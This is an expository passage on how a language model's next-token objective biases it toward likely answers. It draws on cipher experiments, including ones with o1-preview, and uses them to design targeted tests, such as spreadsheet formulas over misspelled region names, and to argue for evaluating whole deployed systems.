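A language model's pull towards likely *answers* is better evidence of the objective's role than its weaker performance on rare tasks. Almost any system that learns from examples does worse on tasks it has seldom seen, whatever its objective. The pull towards likely answers is more specific to a system trained to give likely text a high probability, although human proofreaders also often read the word they expect instead of the one on the page. Training two networks on the same texts with different objectives would better isolate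 the objective's effect.

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated part of the study a year later with o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. The model was much more accurate than those tested earlier, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

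On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare tasks, possibly because the tests had become too easy. The researchers then made two of the tests harder, and the model did better on the common version of each. When sorting words that all began with *i*, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When decoding less likely sentences, it did better when the letters were shifted by 13 places than by 12.

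The length of the model's reasoning differed between tasks even when its accuracy was nearly the same. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but it used far more tokens to reason about the second letters. It also used more tokens when the answer was unlikely text.

The researchers suggest two causes. The model may drift towards likely text while it reasons, or it may favour a line of reasoning because its answer looks plausible. They couldn't test either idea because OpenAI showed users only the length of the reasoning.

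o1-preview is now two years old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current models. The finding remains useful for designing tests. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) builds a set of ciphers on it, with various shifts and with both English words and random nonsense as the hidden text. The skill required is the same throughout, so a model that has really learned the method should do about equally well on all of them. McCoy and colleagues also point to a possible remedy, which is to let the model run code. A short program decodes a shift of 12 as reliably as a shift of 13.

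### The spreadsheet formula as a test case

The fact that a language model only predicts tokens doesn't show that it can't work out which spreadsheet column to add up. To show that, we would need evidence that its next-token distribution can't depend on the column headers, which attention makes available at every step. Correct formulas for many varied new sheets would show that the model can work out which column to add up.

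We also can't conclude that the model must use the headers to predict well. If most training sheets have their amounts in column C, always choosing that column works nearly as well as reading the headers.

The objective is more helpful for choosing difficult cases. Three kinds of sheet seem likely to cause trouble:

- The columns are in an unusual order, so the usual letter is wrong.
- The task needs a similar function with different rules. SUMIFS takes the range to add up first, for example, while the older SUMIF takes it last.
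- The correct formula contains unlikely text. If someone has typed "Nroth" all the way down column B, a formula that looks for "North" will return zero.

The misspelled region name is the closest match to the cipher experiments, because the formula has to reproduce "Nroth" exactly when almost everything in the training texts makes "North" more likely.

Random testing could easily miss this problem. If 2% of users' sheets contain such a misspelling, a random sample of 50 sheets has a 36% chance of including none. A tester who expects the problem because of the training objective can make 50 pairs of sheets that differ only in the spelling, run both formulas in each pair and compare the results. If the model succeeds on 49 of the ordinary sheets and 30 of the misspelled ones, the misspelling has lowered its success rate from 98% to 60%, a drop the tester could not have calculated from the objective.

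We also have to measure how often a model succeeds. If it passes on all 200 sheets in a test, its true failure rate on sheets of that kind is probably below 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. This figure doesn't apply to other kinds of sheet, or to the same model with different instructions or tools.

Lin therefore recommends testing the whole system that people will use, and reporting its prompts, sampling settings and tools. One of his examples is GeneGPT, which lets a language model query genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

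The people who use a system can matter as much as its tools. In a 2024 trial that Lin describes, GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher at diagnosing written cases than doctors without access to it, yet doctors with access did hardly better than those without. In a later trial with the same cases, the doctor and the AI system assessed each case separately, and then the system combined their views. These doctors scored 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using conventional resources. Likewise, a spreadsheet assistant that does well in a developer's test could do badly in an office where nobody checks which columns it used.
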